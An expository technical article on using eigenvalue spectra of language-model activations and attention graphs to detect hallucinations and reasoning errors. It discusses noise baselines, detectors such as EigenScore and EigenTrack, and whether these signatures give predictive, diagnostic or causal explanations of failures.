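# Spectral signatures as explanations of why a language model fails

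## Eigenvalue spectra, noise baselines and what counts as an explanation

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and some of that text is false. Researchers call a fluent falsehood a hallucination. Since 2024, some researchers have tried to detect hallucinations and faulty reasoning by computing a spectral signature, a few numbers that are derived from the eigenvalues of the model's internal activity and describe how that activity spreads out. They often also offer the signature as an explanation of the failure.

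Suppose a model continues "The Colosseum is in" with "Paris". A spectral explanation might be that the model's activity while answering was scattered over unusually many directions, much as random noise would be, and that such activity tends to accompany false answers. A circuit explanation might be that the components that normally look up a landmark's city produced too weak a signal on this prompt, so a general association between famous sights and Paris determined the answer. Both explanations are invented, but real ones take these forms, and both could be true of the same mistake. The spectral explanation summarizes the whole state in a few numbers without identifying any part of it, while the circuit explanation identifies specific parts but takes many experiments to establish for a single behaviour.

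### From hidden activations to a spectrum

At each layer, the model represents every token as a vector, often several thousand numbers long, called the token's hidden activation. Each layer changes the vectors and passes them on, and the last one turns them into scores for the possible next tokens.

To obtain a spectrum, a researcher stacks the vectors for a run of N tokens as the rows of an N × d matrix H, where d is the length of one vector. Some methods first join the vectors from several layers end to end, which makes the rows longer. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) does this in work on speeding up text generation, and *EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) does it for a hallucination detector of the same name.

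After each column's average is subtracted from H, the covariance matrix is C = HᵀH / N. Its (i, j) entry measures how much coordinates i and j vary together across the tokens. The eigenvectors of C are perpendicular directions, and each one's eigenvalue is the variance of the activations along it. The list of these eigenvalues is the covariance spectrum. In the usual reading, given in Ettori's master's thesis *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (2026), a few dominant eigenvalues mean that most of the variation lies in a low-dimensional subspace, and a flatter spectrum means that the variation is spread across many directions.

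For example, suppose four tokens have the vectors (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both columns average zero, and the covariance matrix has 2.5 in both diagonal entries and 1.5 in both off-diagonal entries. Its eigenvalues are 4, along the direction (1, 1), and 1, along (1, −1). The total variance is 5, and four fifths of it lies along (1, 1).

Spectral entropy condenses such a list into one number. Dividing each eigenvalue by the sum of them all gives its share pᵢ, and the entropy is S = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. In the example the shares are 0.8 and 0.2, so S is about 0.50. It would be ln 2, or about 0.69, if the two eigenvalues were equal, which is the maximum for two directions, and 0 if all four tokens lay on one line. Doubling every activation would quadruple both eigenvalues but leave S unchanged, because S depends only on their relative sizes. The exponential of S gives an effective number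 of directions, here about 1.65. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) uses a quantity of this kind to detect hallucinations, and interprets it as an "effective number of semantic categories".

When there are fewer tokens than dimensions, most of the eigenvalues are zero. The matrix HᵀH shares its non-zero eigenvalues with the much smaller token-by-token matrix HHᵀ, as *Layer by Layer* (2025) notes, so a window of 50 tokens yields at most 50 of them however long the vectors are. (Signatures can also come from attention, the weights by which tokens draw information from one another, through the attention Laplacian, a matrix that treats those weights as links between tokens.)

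### What pure noise looks like

An eigenvalue of 4 is hard to interpret without knowing how large the eigenvalues would be by chance. If the activations had no structure, and each coordinate were an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1, the true variance would be 1 in every direction. With unlimited tokens, every eigenvalue would then equal 1. With a limited number, the eigenvalues scatter because the sample varies more in some directions than in others by chance, and the eigenvalue computation finds the directions where it varies most.

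The Marchenko-Pastur law, published in 1967, gives the width of the scatter, which depends on q, the number of dimensions divided by the number of samples. As both numbers grow with q fixed, the non-zero eigenvalues of noise with variance σ² fill the interval from a = σ²(1 − √q)² to b = σ²(1 + √q)². For unit variance and q up to 1, their density at a point x is √((b − x)(x − a)) / (2πqx). At q = 0.5, or two samples per dimension, the interval runs from about 0.09 to 2.91, so the largest eigenvalue is about 34 times the smallest even though the true eigenvalues are all equal. With a hundred samples per dimension, the interval shrinks to between 0.81 and 1.21.

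The law can serve as a baseline because, under pure independent noise, the top and bottom eigenvalues converge to the edges of the interval, as Baik and Silverstein (2004) recall in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*. An eigenvalue well above the upper edge is therefore evidence against such noise.

Hidden activations usually have far more dimensions than there are tokens in the window. Ettori and colleagues settle on windows of 25 to 50 tokens. For 50 tokens and a single layer with 4,096 dimensions, a common width for models with seven billion parameters, q is about 82. The law then predicts that pure noise will have almost 99% of its eigenvalues at zero and the other 50 between about 65 and 101. Because those 50 are within a factor of 1.6 of one another, the non-zero spectrum is nearly flat and its spectral entropy is close to the maximum, ln 50.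 This is why researchers associate high entropy with noise.

### When a signal becomes visible

The spiked covariance model, which the statistician Iain Johnstone introduced, adds real patterns to the noise. Every direction has noise variance σ², and a few directions have extra variance θ, so the true eigenvalue there is σ² + θ. In data, a spike is an eigenvalue outside the range noise would produce, and a real pattern yields one only if it is strong enough. Baik and Silverstein proved that with unit noise, a true eigenvalue ℓ produces an observed eigenvalue above the noise range only if ℓ exceeds 1 + √q. The observed eigenvalue is then larger than the true one, at ℓ + qℓ/(ℓ − 1).

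At q = 0.5 the threshold is 1.71. The last column below gives the squared overlap between the estimated and true directions (1 for a perfect match, 0 for none), calculated with a formula that *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) reviews.

| True eigenvalue | Largest eigenvalue in the sample | Visible above 2.91? | Squared overlap with the true direction |
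|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.91 | no | 0 |
| 2.2 | 3.12 | yes | 0.46 |
| 3 | 3.75 | yes | 0.70 |
| 4 | 4.67 | yes | 0.81 |

If a real pattern has one and a half times the variance of the noise, then with four or fewer samples per dimension the top eigenvalue is, in the limit, exactly where noise alone would put it. With more samples, the pattern becomes visible. Baik and Silverstein checked the theory with 2,000 samples in 1,000 dimensions and true eigenvalues of 3 and 4. The two largest sample eigenvalues were 3.78 and 4.59 for Gaussian data, and 3.76 and 4.67 for data built from random plus and minus ones. So the noise need not be Gaussian, as long as it is independent.

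The EigenTrack paper sets this threshold too high. Ettori and colleagues define θ as the extra variance and require θ > σ²(1 + √q), which they call equivalent to a true eigenvalue above σ²(1 + √q)². Sakuma and Valeau (2026), in *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes*, restate the classical result in the same notation: the extra variance must exceed σ²√q, so the true eigenvalue must exceed σ²(1 + √q). EigenTrack applies this bound on the true eigenvalue to the extra variance. Its two conditions also aren't equivalent, since at q = 0.5 and σ² = 1 they require true eigenvalues above 2.71 and 2.91. A true eigenvalue of 2.2 fails both, yet it appears in the sample spectrum at 3.12, above the noise edge of 2.91. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the condition on θ. None of the features that Ettori and colleagues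 list for their detector uses the threshold, so the error doesn't affect its scores. But anyone who uses the printed condition to separate signal from noise would dismiss some detectable patterns as noise.

Short windows are much less forgiving than the table suggests. With 50 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, the threshold climbs to about 10 times the noise variance. A direction with 20 times the noise variance would appear near 106, against a noise edge of 101, and by the formula for fluctuations that Sakuma and Valeau restate, chance alone would shift it by 3.5 or so from one window to the next. Its squared overlap with the true direction would be around 0.15. (These are large-sample formulas, so at 50 tokens the figures are rough.)

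Independent noise may also be the wrong kind of noise to compare with. The Marchenko-Pastur law assumes independent coordinates and independent samples, but the tokens of a sentence depend on one another by design. Ettori and colleagues argue that normalisation layers and the usual training methods leave the coordinates only weakly correlated. However, *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) models the spectra of feed-forward layers, one of the two main kinds of layer in a language model, as power laws, in which the k-th eigenvalue falls off as k to the power −α, with no flat floor of noise beneath a few spikes. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) passed a set of photographs through three kinds of image network and found near power laws at every layer, even in untrained networks with random weights. Distance from the Marchenko-Pastur law is still a usable measure,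 but an eigenvalue above the law's upper edge shows only that the activations are not independent noise, which they were never likely to be. Showing that the eigenvalue reflects something the model learned requires a further comparison.

### Scoring a detector and tracing a circuit

A signature becomes a detector once it assigns each answer a score. Researchers usually grade detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose three wrong answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two right ones score 0.5 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one, and the wrong answer scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Because AUROC depends only on ranking, anything that rises with failure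 has a good AUROC, whatever the reason, and the obscurity of the question might predict failure as well as an eigenvalue does.

Circuit researchers study a model by intervening on it. A circuit is a set of named components, and the connections between them, that carries out a particular computation. The components may be attention heads (which move information between tokens), feed-forward layers or single neurons. The bluntest test is ablation, in which the researcher removes a component or overwrites its output, often with zeros or its average over a dataset, and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the objection that both of these replacements can push the model into states it would never normally reach.

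Activation patching is more selective, because it replaces activations with others from a real run of the same model. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", pasting the saved activations into one component at a time, and measures how the scores for "Paris" and "Rome" change. Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, the scores shift when the patched component processes the landmark, but not when it handles English grammar or the expectation that a place name comes next.

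To study the mistaken "Paris", a researcher could find a rewording that the model answers correctly and paste activations from that run into the failing one. A component that brings back "Rome" is sufficient to repair the answer. Pasting from the failing run into the correct one shows which components are necessary for the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two experiments can disagree. If the output depends on components A and B together, repairing only one does nothing, while damaging either one breaks the behaviour. If either component is enough by itself, repairing one restores the behaviour, while damaging only one does nothing. A researcher who runs only one of the two experiments can therefore miss most of a circuit.

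### Three claims that "explains" can mean

A researcher who writes that a spectral signature explains a failure may be making a predictive, diagnostic or causal claim.

The predictive claim is that the signature distinguishes failures from successes, and a good AUROC on fresh data supports it. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) defends such correlational work on neural networks by pointing to genetics, where correlational studies have linked red hair to painkiller tolerance. A detector that stops a bad answer before it reaches a patient is useful even if nobody knows why it works. Still, it supplies what philosophers call a descriptive model, which, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes, does not aim to capture a system's causal structure.

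The diagnostic claim is that the signature shows what kind of failure occurred. The model that answered "Paris" may never have learned where the Colosseum is, may have learned it but failed to retrieve it, or may have followed a misleading sentence earlier in the conversation. These faults call for different remedies. A signature can diagnose them only if they leave different marks on the spectrum. A high AUROC for separating failure from success does not show that they do, because all three might raise the entropy by the same amount. This is a problem of identifiability, which is whether a measurement can in principle tell two different internal states apart. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Looking at them or weighing them cannot distinguish them, but a magnet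 can. Evidence for a diagnostic claim has to come from failures whose kind is already known, and if two kinds produce the same spectrum, no classifier working from that spectrum can tell them apart.

The causal claim is that the signature corresponds to something that, if changed, would have changed the outcome. The standard for this claim comes from the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes that account as holding that C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or the probability of E. An explanation must also answer "what-if-things-had-been-different questions" about how E would have come out had C taken other values. This requirement excludes factors that are true but irrelevant. We can reliably predict that a man who takes birth control pills will not become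 pregnant, but the pills don't explain why, because he would not have become pregnant without them either.

An intervention, in this sense, changes one variable, C, to test whether it causes another, E. The encyclopedia's companion entry, *Causation and Manipulability*, lists Woodward's conditions: the intervention alone must fix the value of C, it must not affect E except through C, it must not share a cause with E that affects E by a route bypassing C, and it must leave E's other causes as they were. The standard example is a barometer, whose needle drops before storms because low pressure causes both. Pushing the needle down by hand does not cause a storm.

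A spectral signature could predict errors without contributing to them, and observation alone cannot show whether it contributes. Let X be the obscurity of a question, Y the spectral entropy and Z the tendency to err. Suppose that Y = aX + U and Z = bX + cY + V, where U and V stand for everything else, so that entropy contributes to error. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = dX + W, where d = b + ac and W = cU + V. Read as a causal model, this new equation describes a world in which entropy contributes nothing to error. Both worlds produce identical correlations among X, Y and Z, and therefore identical AUROCs. They differ only when someone sets Y from outside. This problem is general. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a proof that, for almost all causal models, observational data do not fully determine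 what interventions would do.

Joshi and colleagues think that interpretability research routinely overlooks this gap. In their example, a researcher who can read from a layer whether a model will refuse a request has shown that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes the refusal. Similar mistakes occur in work on spectra. Ettori describes outlier eigenvalues as "carriers of causal information" when presenting a method that compresses a network by projecting it onto the outlying directions and retraining it. The network stays accurate, which is evidence that those directions suffice for a retrained network, but not that an outlying eigenvalue caused any answer the original network gave.

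Circuit research has an advantage here because ablation and patching are interventions. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats each layer as an equation in a causal model, so setting a neuron to zero replaces only part of one equation. But Joshi and colleagues point out that ablating a circuit shows the effect of that particular ablation on the prompts tested, and does not establish that the behaviour is located only in that circuit. The question about the Colosseum is harder still, because it is about a counterfactual, namely what would have made the model answer "Rome" on one occasion. Average effects over many prompts are not enough to answer it.

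Woodward's account does not require a cause to be small or to be a component. Hooke's law for springs counts as explanatory within the range of stretching where it holds, even though it leaves out atoms. Physicists explain the similar behaviour of magnets and fluids near their critical points by showing that the microscopic details do not matter, although philosophers dispute whether that explanation is causal. So the overall shape of a model's activity could in principle cause its errors, and a list of attention heads could turn out to be the wrong level of description. This is hard to test because an eigenvalue summarises activations. An experimenter can change it only by changing the activations, which feed every later layer in ways that may be unrelated to the spectrum. If an experimenter lowers the entropy and the model then answers "Rome", some other change that accompanied the lower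 entropy may have caused the answer.

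## The case for reading hallucination from hidden activations

To produce each token, a language model reduces thousands of numbers to a single choice, and a guess reads the same as a well-supported answer. If the hidden activations differ between the two, measuring them could reveal errors that the text doesn't show. *INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument for EigenScore, which later spectral detectors use as a baseline.

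### Disagreement among sampled answers

To compute EigenScore, a researcher has the model answer the same question several times, usually ten, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. Chen and colleagues represent each answer by the hidden activation of its last token at the middle layer, which worked better in their tests than an average over tokens. They then form a K × K covariance matrix M, where K is the number of answers and each entry measures how similar the vectors of two answers are. The score is

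E = (1/K) log det(M + αI) = (1/K) Σᵢ log λᵢ,

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of M + αI. (The determinant of a matrix is the product of its eigenvalues, so its logarithm is the sum of theirs.) The constant α is 0.001, and it keeps any eigenvalue from being zero, where the logarithm would be infinite.

If all ten answers mean the same thing, their vectors nearly coincide, so one eigenvalue is large and the other nine are at the minimum of 0.001. Answers with different meanings point in different directions and raise more eigenvalues above that minimum. Chen and colleagues justify the formula by noting that the entropy of a multivariate Gaussian is half the log-determinant of its covariance matrix, plus a constant. Under this interpretation, EigenScore measures the model's uncertainty about the meaning of its answer, regardless of wording.

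The paper lists the eigenvalues for several questions put to LLaMA-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. It treats a score above −1.74 as a sign of hallucination.

| Question | Sampled answers | Eigenvalues above the floor | EigenScore | Flagged? | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who did the United States win its independence from? | "Britain", "England", "Great Britain" | 3 | −2.23 | no | right |
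| Where does the Highway of Heroes start and end? | several different routes | 9 | −1.05 | yes | wrong |
| Who won the most Stanley Cups? | "the Detroit Red Wings" every time | 1 | −2.63 | no | wrong |

The one large eigenvalue in the last row is 5.235. With base-10 logarithms, which reproduce the printed scores, the calculation is (0.719 − 9 × 3) / 10 = −2.63.

The question about independence shows why one might prefer activations to text. A rival method that measures word overlap flagged the correct answer because "Britain" and "England" share no words, but their activations were close enough for EigenScore to pass it. However, EigenScore cannot distinguish a wrong answer from a correct one when the model repeats it every time. On the hockey question, the model gave the same wrong answer every time, when the team with the most Stanley Cups is the Montreal Canadiens. On another question,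 it correctly answered "electors" every time. Both questions scored −2.63.

Chen and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by clipping the most extreme activations in the second-to-last layer. They had noticed that questions with many extreme values tended to produce the same wrong answer repeatedly. For example, the model kept crediting Freddie Mercury with the vocals on "The Great Gig in the Sky", which Clare Torry sang. The fault is built into the method, and clipping raised EigenScore's AUROC only slightly, from 0.793 to 0.804, on a set of conversational questions.

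EigenScore reached AUROCs between about 0.77 and 0.84 on four question-answering datasets and three models. On the conversational questions, it reached 0.804 with LLaMA-7B, compared with 0.748 for word overlap and 0.641 for perplexity, which measures how improbable the model found its own tokens. Perplexity did slightly better on trivia questions, where most answers are one or two words long. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* retested EigenScore on newer models and found AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.85. It also tested semantic entropy, which uses a separate language model to group the sampled answers by meaning, then computes the entropy of the groups. The two methods' average AUROCs differed by less than 0.004 for each of the three models.

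That near-tie supports the claim that EigenScore measures disagreement in meaning, since a method that measures such disagreement from the text performs almost identically. But it also suggests that looking inside the model added little, at least when ten answers were available to compare.

### One answer, token by token

Sampling ten answers takes a lot of computation, and the score is available only after the model has finished all ten. Ettori and colleagues' detector, EigenTrack, uses only the answer the user sees and updates its estimate at every token.

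For each token, the detector joins the hidden activations of several layers into one long vector. According to *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models*, one layer in every three or four is enough because neighbouring layers have similar spectra. The vectors for the most recent N tokens form the rows of the matrix H, and each new vector replaces the oldest. Monitoring eight layers of a 32-layer model of width 4,096, with N = 30, would give a matrix with 30 rows and 32,768 columns.

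The next step is a singular value decomposition, which factors H into perpendicular directions, each with a strength called its singular value. Squaring a singular value and dividing by N gives an eigenvalue of HᵀH / N without building that matrix, which would have over a billion entries in the example. The formula does not subtract the average activation first. Ettori and colleagues argue that the model's normalisation layers already centre the activations, but layer normalisation centres the coordinates within each token, not each coordinate across tokens. The leading eigenvalue may therefore partly reflect what all the tokens in the window have in common.

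The detector computes 22 descriptors from the eigenvalues. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* gives formulas for the main ones and the following interpretations.

| Descriptor | Calculation | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Leading eigenvalue sum | λ₁ + … + λ₅ | large: variance lies in a few structured directions |
| Spectral entropy | −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ | large: activity is diffuse |
| Gap ratio | λᵢ / λᵢ₊₁ | large: strong directions stand clear of the rest |
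| Divergence from noise | distance between the observed spectrum and the Marchenko-Pastur law | small: activity resembles noise |
| Tracy-Widom probability | chance that the top eigenvalue exceeds the noise edge by a given margin | a large excess: a non-random direction is present |
| Skewness | asymmetry of the eigenvalues around their mean | positive: a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest |

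The last component is a small recurrent network, which reads the 22 numbers for each token in order and carries a memory of 16 numbers from one step to the next. It outputs the probability that the language model is hallucinating. Ettori and colleagues trained three versions, a plain recurrent network and two with learned gates that control what stays in memory. The gated recurrent unit (GRU), one of the two gated versions, consistently did best, and the AUROCs below are for the GRU unless otherwise stated. The language model doesn't change. An operator could use a high probability to stop the answer, make the model look up evidence or lower the randomness of its sampling.

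### Swapped questions and legal questions

Ettori and colleagues automatically generated the many labelled examples needed to train the classifier. They took passages from a version of the hallucination benchmark HaluEval that draws on the question-answering dataset HotpotQA. Half the time, according to *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models*, they used an eight-billion-parameter LLaMa model to replace the passage's question with one that the passage could not answer. The model under study then answered, and another language model judged whether the answer was factual. Most of the "hallucinated" examples are therefore answers to questions unrelated to the passage, so the classifier could learn signs of a mismatched question as well as of a falsehood.

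They also trained the detector to recognise out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike those in the model's training data. The ordinary examples were general questions from WebQuestions, and the unusual ones came from EurLex, a collection of European legal texts that they assume the models had not seen. The label depends on which collection a question came from, so a correct answer about European law would still count as out-of-distribution.

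EigenTrack's AUROC for hallucination ranged from 0.82 to 0.94 across seven models with one to eight billion parameters. On LLaMa-7B it was 0.894. The closest competitor there, at 0.871, was LapEigvals, a detector that uses eigenvalues of the attention Laplacian. INSIDE reached 0.810, and SelfCheckGPT, which compares the text of several sampled answers, reached 0.809. Part of EigenTrack's lead over INSIDE and SelfCheckGPT may come from its labelled training examples, since neither of them trains a classifier.

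For out-of-distribution inputs, the AUROC ranged from 0.855 to 0.958. On LLaMa-7B, however, the 22 spectral features and the recurrent network scored 0.924, barely better than ODIN, an older method based on the model's output scores (0.921), and a simple measure of the angle between vectors (0.920). Neither of those two methods used labelled examples of unusual inputs.

In *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models*, the hallucination detector does little better than guessing from the first token or two. It improves most steeply between 8 and 16 tokens and gains little after about 32. Ettori and colleagues conclude that hallucination leaves internal traces well before the error becomes explicit in the text. The results support early stopping, because a detector that works after 16 tokens could cut short a 128-token answer. But they don't establish that the traces come before the error.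 An answer can state a wrong name or date within 16 tokens, and the results don't show where the first false word appeared in each answer. Testing the early-warning claim would require marking that word and measuring the AUROC on the tokens before it.

### Drift towards noise

In the revised paper, Ettori and colleagues explain the signal as a drift towards noise. While a model gives a well-grounded answer, the activations for successive tokens are strongly correlated because they belong to one coherent line of processing, so a few large eigenvalues account for most of the variance. When the model starts to hallucinate, the correlations decay and the variance spreads over more directions, which moves the spectrum towards what the Marchenko-Pastur law predicts for independent noise. In the spiked covariance model, this means that the real patterns weaken until their eigenvalues fall within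 the range of noise.

Suppose the four largest eigenvalues are 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 during a factual answer, and 3, 2.5, 2.5 and 2 during a hallucinated one. Both sets add up to 10. The entropy over these four rises from 0.71 to 1.38, just below its maximum of 1.39, while the ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second falls from 8 to 1.2. These numbers are invented, but *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* reports changes in the same direction for real sequences, with hallucinated answers having higher entropy, narrower gaps and a smaller divergence from the noise law.

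This explanation has several strengths. Its reference point, the noise law, is fixed and does not have to be learned from examples of failure. Because the explanation concerns the state as a whole, it might cover errors that no single component causes. It also predicts that a model whose activity is gradually losing structure should produce a trend in the descriptors, which a classifier with a memory should detect better than one given a single snapshot. Ettori and colleagues credit this memory with much of EigenTrack's advantage over LapEigvals, although the two detectors also start from different matrices, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of memory. The improvement with model size (from 0.842 on LLaMa-1B to 0.894 on LLaMa-7B) also fits their view, if larger models have more structure to lose. Based on such results, *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* credits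 the detector with "interpretable insights into why and when failures occur".

The AUROCs support this account less than they appear to. A trained classifier would score just as well if hallucinated spectra were less like noise than factual ones, because it learns whichever direction separates the labelled examples. Ettori and colleagues first published the same scores with the opposite explanation. The evidence for drift comes from the descriptors, which they plot over 80 steps for one of the seven models, LLaMa-3B.

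Activations are far from independent noise even when the model is wrong, so "noise-like" can only mean that hallucinated spectra are somewhat flatter than factual ones. A flatter spectrum might come from lost structure, or equally from added structure if the model were representing several things at once.

### Conflict as a source of spread

*D-Score* (Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues, 2026) explains the spread this way. Its score is computed from one layer in a single pass through the model, without a trained classifier. The score is the number of singular values that are at least 1/τ times the largest, where τ is a tolerance the researcher chooses. With τ = 5 and singular values of 10, 6 and 1, the cutoff is 10/5 = 2, and two values are above it, so the score is 2.

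Their idea is that a false statement can conflict with information the model holds, so the model's activations may encode both the statement and traces of counter-evidence or doubt. They split the activation matrix into a coherent part S and a conflict part C, and assume that C's directions are perpendicular to S's and that C's largest singular value is no greater than S's. The singular values of S + C are then those of S and C pooled. If q of the values from C exceed the cutoff, the score rises by at least q. In the example, a conflict part with singular values of 4 and 3 would raise the score from 2 to 4. In this account, the extra directions are not random. They carry information, and a model with no relevant knowledge would not produce them.

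Raimondi and colleagues tested the score on texts in which people had marked the hallucinations. Its AUROCs were 0.63 to 0.67 on FAVA-Annotation, a set of general factual texts, and 0.57 to 0.62 on summaries from RAGTruth, where the facts have to come from a supplied document. These figures are for the best layer of each model, so a detector whose layer was fixed in advance might do worse. They are far below EigenTrack's, but the two studies differ in their models, texts and methods, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from using human labels instead of swapped questions. The score did beat an earlier spectral score on every model and both datasets; the earlier score's AUROCs were 0.52 to 0.58.

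If conflict causes the spread, the score should work best on falsehoods that the model can recognise. To check this, Raimondi and colleagues asked each model whether each text contained a hallucination, then dropped the hallucinated texts that it failed to flag. The AUROC rose from 0.670 to 0.725 on Llama-3-8B, but only from 0.639 to 0.655 on Vicuna-7B, and it stayed at about 0.63 on Llama-2-7B. They take the Llama-3-8B result as proof that much of the detector's error comes from falsehoods the model cannot recognise. However, the filtered Llama-3-8B subset had only 118 texts, and the rival score, which they did not design to measure conflict, improved by about as much.

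The experiment also has each model read a finished text, while EigenTrack follows a model as it writes. A conflict between a text and a model's knowledge might well explain why reading a falsehood affects the model's activations, but it doesn't explain why a model would write the falsehood, particularly if it holds information to the contrary. Raimondi and colleagues interpret their number more cautiously than Ettori does, calling it "a risk signal rather than ... a direct test of truth".

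### How legible the features are

Ettori describes spectral statistics as "a compact and interpretable lens on model behavior". Part of the claim is that each statistic has a definite meaning. Entropy and gap ratios have formulas, and we know in advance what a high or low value indicates, unlike with the weights of an ordinary classifier.

The interpretations don't always hold up, though. A large leading eigenvalue sum is supposed to indicate structure, yet in the plots in *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models*, hallucinated answers have both larger sums and higher entropy. This can happen if the activations are larger overall. Doubling the flat spectrum from the earlier example gives 6, 5, 5 and 4. The entropy is still 1.38, but the two leading eigenvalues now add up to 11, compared with 9 for the structured spectrum. So the sum depends on both concentration and overall size,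 and only concentration is related to noise. The same problem affects "spectral power", the mean or sum of the eigenvalues, which Ettori and colleagues find to be among the most informative features. It measures the size of the activations, which the drift account doesn't cover.

The other part of the claim is that a few features account for most of the detector's performance. To test it, Ettori and colleagues trained a separate GRU on each of the 1,540 possible sets of three features. The results for the LLaMa models are below, with INSIDE for comparison.

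| Model | Worst three features | Best three features | All 22 features | INSIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa-1B | 0.644 | 0.774 | 0.842 | 0.753 |
| LLaMa-3B | 0.662 | 0.779 | 0.861 | 0.831 |
| LLaMa-7B | 0.698 | 0.789 | 0.894 | 0.810 |

The paper concludes that "a compact and interpretable feature set is sufficient". The best sets tend to include the features motivated by theory (divergence from the noise law, leading eigenvalues and gaps), which gives the theory some support. But on LLaMa-7B, going from the best three features to all 22 raises the score by 0.105, more than the 0.091 difference between the worst three and the best three. A detector that used only the best three would fall behind INSIDE on the two larger models, even though choosing the best of 1,540 sets probably inflates its score. Even the worst three features keep half of the full detector's advantage over guessing,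 so the signal is spread more evenly across the features than the conclusion suggests.

From LLaMa-1B to LLaMa-7B, the full detector gained 0.052, while the best three features gained only 0.015. Most of the improvement with scale therefore comes from how a recurrent network combines many features over time, which has no simple description. EigenScore is less accurate in this comparison, but anyone who doubts a high score can read the ten answers and check whether they disagree with one another.

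Ettori and colleagues also use SHAP, a standard method from game theory for dividing a classifier's output among its inputs. It credits each feature with the average change in the output when that feature is added to the others. Suppose a detector gives 0.5 on average and 0.9 for a particular answer. SHAP might attribute 0.25 of the 0.4 difference to high entropy and 0.15 to a narrow gap. For the GRU on LLaMa-3B, divergence from the noise law, the leading gaps and entropy received the most credit, and the top ten features together received nearly 80%.

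The SHAP scores show which features led the classifier to flag an answer, which is useful for debugging false alarms, but they don't show why the language model produced a false answer. The three recurrent networks used the same activations from the same language model and had similar AUROCs (0.861 for the GRU, 0.844 for the other gated network and 0.832 for the plain one). Yet the other gated network relied mainly on the largest eigenvalues and entropy, while the plain network gave much of its weight to the mean and the median. Different classifiers can produce similar results from different features because the features all come from the same few eigenvalues and overlap heavily. The language model's errors were the same in all three cases, so the differences in the SHAP scores must come from the classifiers.

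## The case for reading reasoning errors from attention

A proof can fail because a late step doesn't follow from the earlier ones. If a language model drew on the wrong tokens when it wrote that step, the covariance spectrum might not reveal the mistake, because shuffling the tokens' vectors doesn't change the spectrum. Attention weights record which tokens drew on which, so several researchers have searched them for signs of faulty reasoning.

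### From attention weights to a graph

For each token, an attention head computes weights over that token and the ones before it. These weights add up to 1 and determine how much each of those tokens contributes to the head's output for the current token. The weights for all tokens form a matrix A, whose (i, j) entry is the weight that token i gives to token j. Everything above the diagonal is zero because no token can attend to a later one.

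Suppose there are three tokens. The first can attend only to itself. The second gives 0.8 of its attention to the first and 0.2 to itself, and the third gives 0.2 to each of the other two and 0.6 to itself. We treat the tokens as nodes of a graph and the attention weights as links. Attention has a direction, but the standard theory of graph spectra requires undirected links, so the usual first step is to symmetrise the attention matrix A by averaging it with its transpose, W = (A + Aᵀ)/2. The link between the first two tokens then has weight 0.4, and the links between each of them and the third have weight 0.1.

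The attention Laplacian is L = D − W, where D is the diagonal matrix of W's row sums. The weights that tokens give themselves cancel, and L has the rows (0.5, −0.4, −0.1), (−0.4, 0.5, −0.1) and (−0.1, −0.1, 0.2). Multiplying L by (1, 1, 1) gives zero, multiplying it by (1, 1, −2) gives 0.3 times that vector, and multiplying it by (1, −1, 0) gives 0.9 times that vector. The eigenvalues are therefore 0, 0.3 and 0.9.

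The smallest eigenvalue of such a matrix is always 0. The second smallest, here 0.3, is the Fiedler value, which measures how well connected the graph is. Its eigenvector, (1, 1, −2), separates the third token from the other two, where the graph's links are weakest. If the third token gave 0.4 of its attention to each of the others, the Fiedler value would double to 0.6. If it attended only to itself, the graph would split in two and the value would be 0. In a longer text, a low Fiedler value indicates that some group of tokens has only weak links to the rest. *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations* (2026), which uses a normalised version to study how models process number sequences, interprets a larger value as "a more globally integrated attention graph".

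### A probe on the largest eigenvalues

The idea of a bottleneck also motivated LapEigvals, one of the detectors that Ettori and colleagues compared with EigenTrack. Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, hypothesise that hallucinations are related to a disturbance of information flow caused by some form of bottleneck. Their Laplacian differs from the one above in that they build one for each head, don't symmetrise it, and define a token's degree as the average attention it receives from itself and later tokens. The resulting matrix is triangular, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries. Each one is the average attention a token receives minus the attention it gives itself.

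In the three-token example, the first token receives attention weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.2, which average 0.67. Its weight on itself is 1, so its eigenvalue is 0.67 − 1 = −0.33. The other two eigenvalues are 0, and none of the three corresponds to the Fiedler value of 0.3.

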